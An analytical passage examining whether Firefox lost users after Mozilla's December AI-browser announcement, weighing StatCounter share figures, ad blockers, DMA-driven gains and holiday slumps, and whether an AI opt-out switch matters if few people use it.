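Mozilla's user numbers show no obvious drop after the December announcement. A drop might have been visible if many objectors had left because of it. Windows Central's *Firefox is becoming an AI‑powered browser* (2025) put Firefox at more than 200 million monthly users in December, and Mansfeld and Inden still gave about 200 million in July. Mozilla's public chart is mostly flat from 2021 to the start of 2026. In June, another article by PiunikaWeb (2026) found that monthly users were largely stable and daily users were increasing.

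Headlines that month were much more negative. TechSpot's *Firefox has an ambitious new roadmap* (2026) reported that the browser was losing "millions of users a month". The article's only figures, from StatCounter, showed Firefox's share of desktop browsing falling from 5.88% in May 2025 to 3.79% in May 2026.

That is a fall of more than a third, which is hard to reconcile with a stable number of users, because desktop browsing as a whole would have had to grow by 55% in a year. StatCounter's figure then rose back to 6.11% in September, according to TechnologyChecker. Firefox is unlikely to have lost a third of its desktop use and regained it all in four months, so much of the fall was probably a measurement problem.

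A Mozilla engineer who posts as skyschub suggested ad blockers as one cause. StatCounter counts page views with a script on websites, and ad blockers may stop that script because they treat it as a tracker. PiunikaWeb replied that people use ad blockers in other browsers too. That objection is fair, because ad blockers would explain a fall only if Firefox users had started blocking the script more than other people did. Ad blockers might still explain why StatCounter's figures for Firefox are low in general.

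The totals could have stayed stable even if people left, however, because new users may have replaced them. PC Gamer reported that Firefox had gained six million users since 2024 thanks to the EU's Digital Markets Act, a law that restricts large technology companies. That is three times the rough estimate above of how many people turned on the switch. Gains like that could easily offset a loss of one or two million users after December.

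The timing makes a small loss even harder to see. The protest began on 16 December, and chutten, the Mozilla employee who wrote the January post about Firefox's user numbers, described holiday slumps in both December and January. People who left in anger would have stopped using Firefox just as many others were away from their computers. Mozilla could compare that winter with earlier ones and check how many of the missing users came back. The public figures so far rule out a mass departure, but not the loss of a million or two users.

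### Does the option matter if few people use it?

The low figures are consistent with Enzor-DeMeo's conclusion, but they don't support it. People who value having the option but don't need it leave the switch off, and so do people who have never heard of it or don't care. If 40% had used the switch, he could have argued even more easily that it mattered.

There are better reasons to think he is right. Users asked for a single switch before Mozilla announced one, and many said they worried about features that didn't exist yet. Such a user might be glad to have the switch but wait to see what Mozilla adds before turning it on.

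The experiment described above could test this too. If having the switch reassures people, those who see a message about it should be more likely to stay with Firefox, or more willing to try an AI feature, than those who don't.
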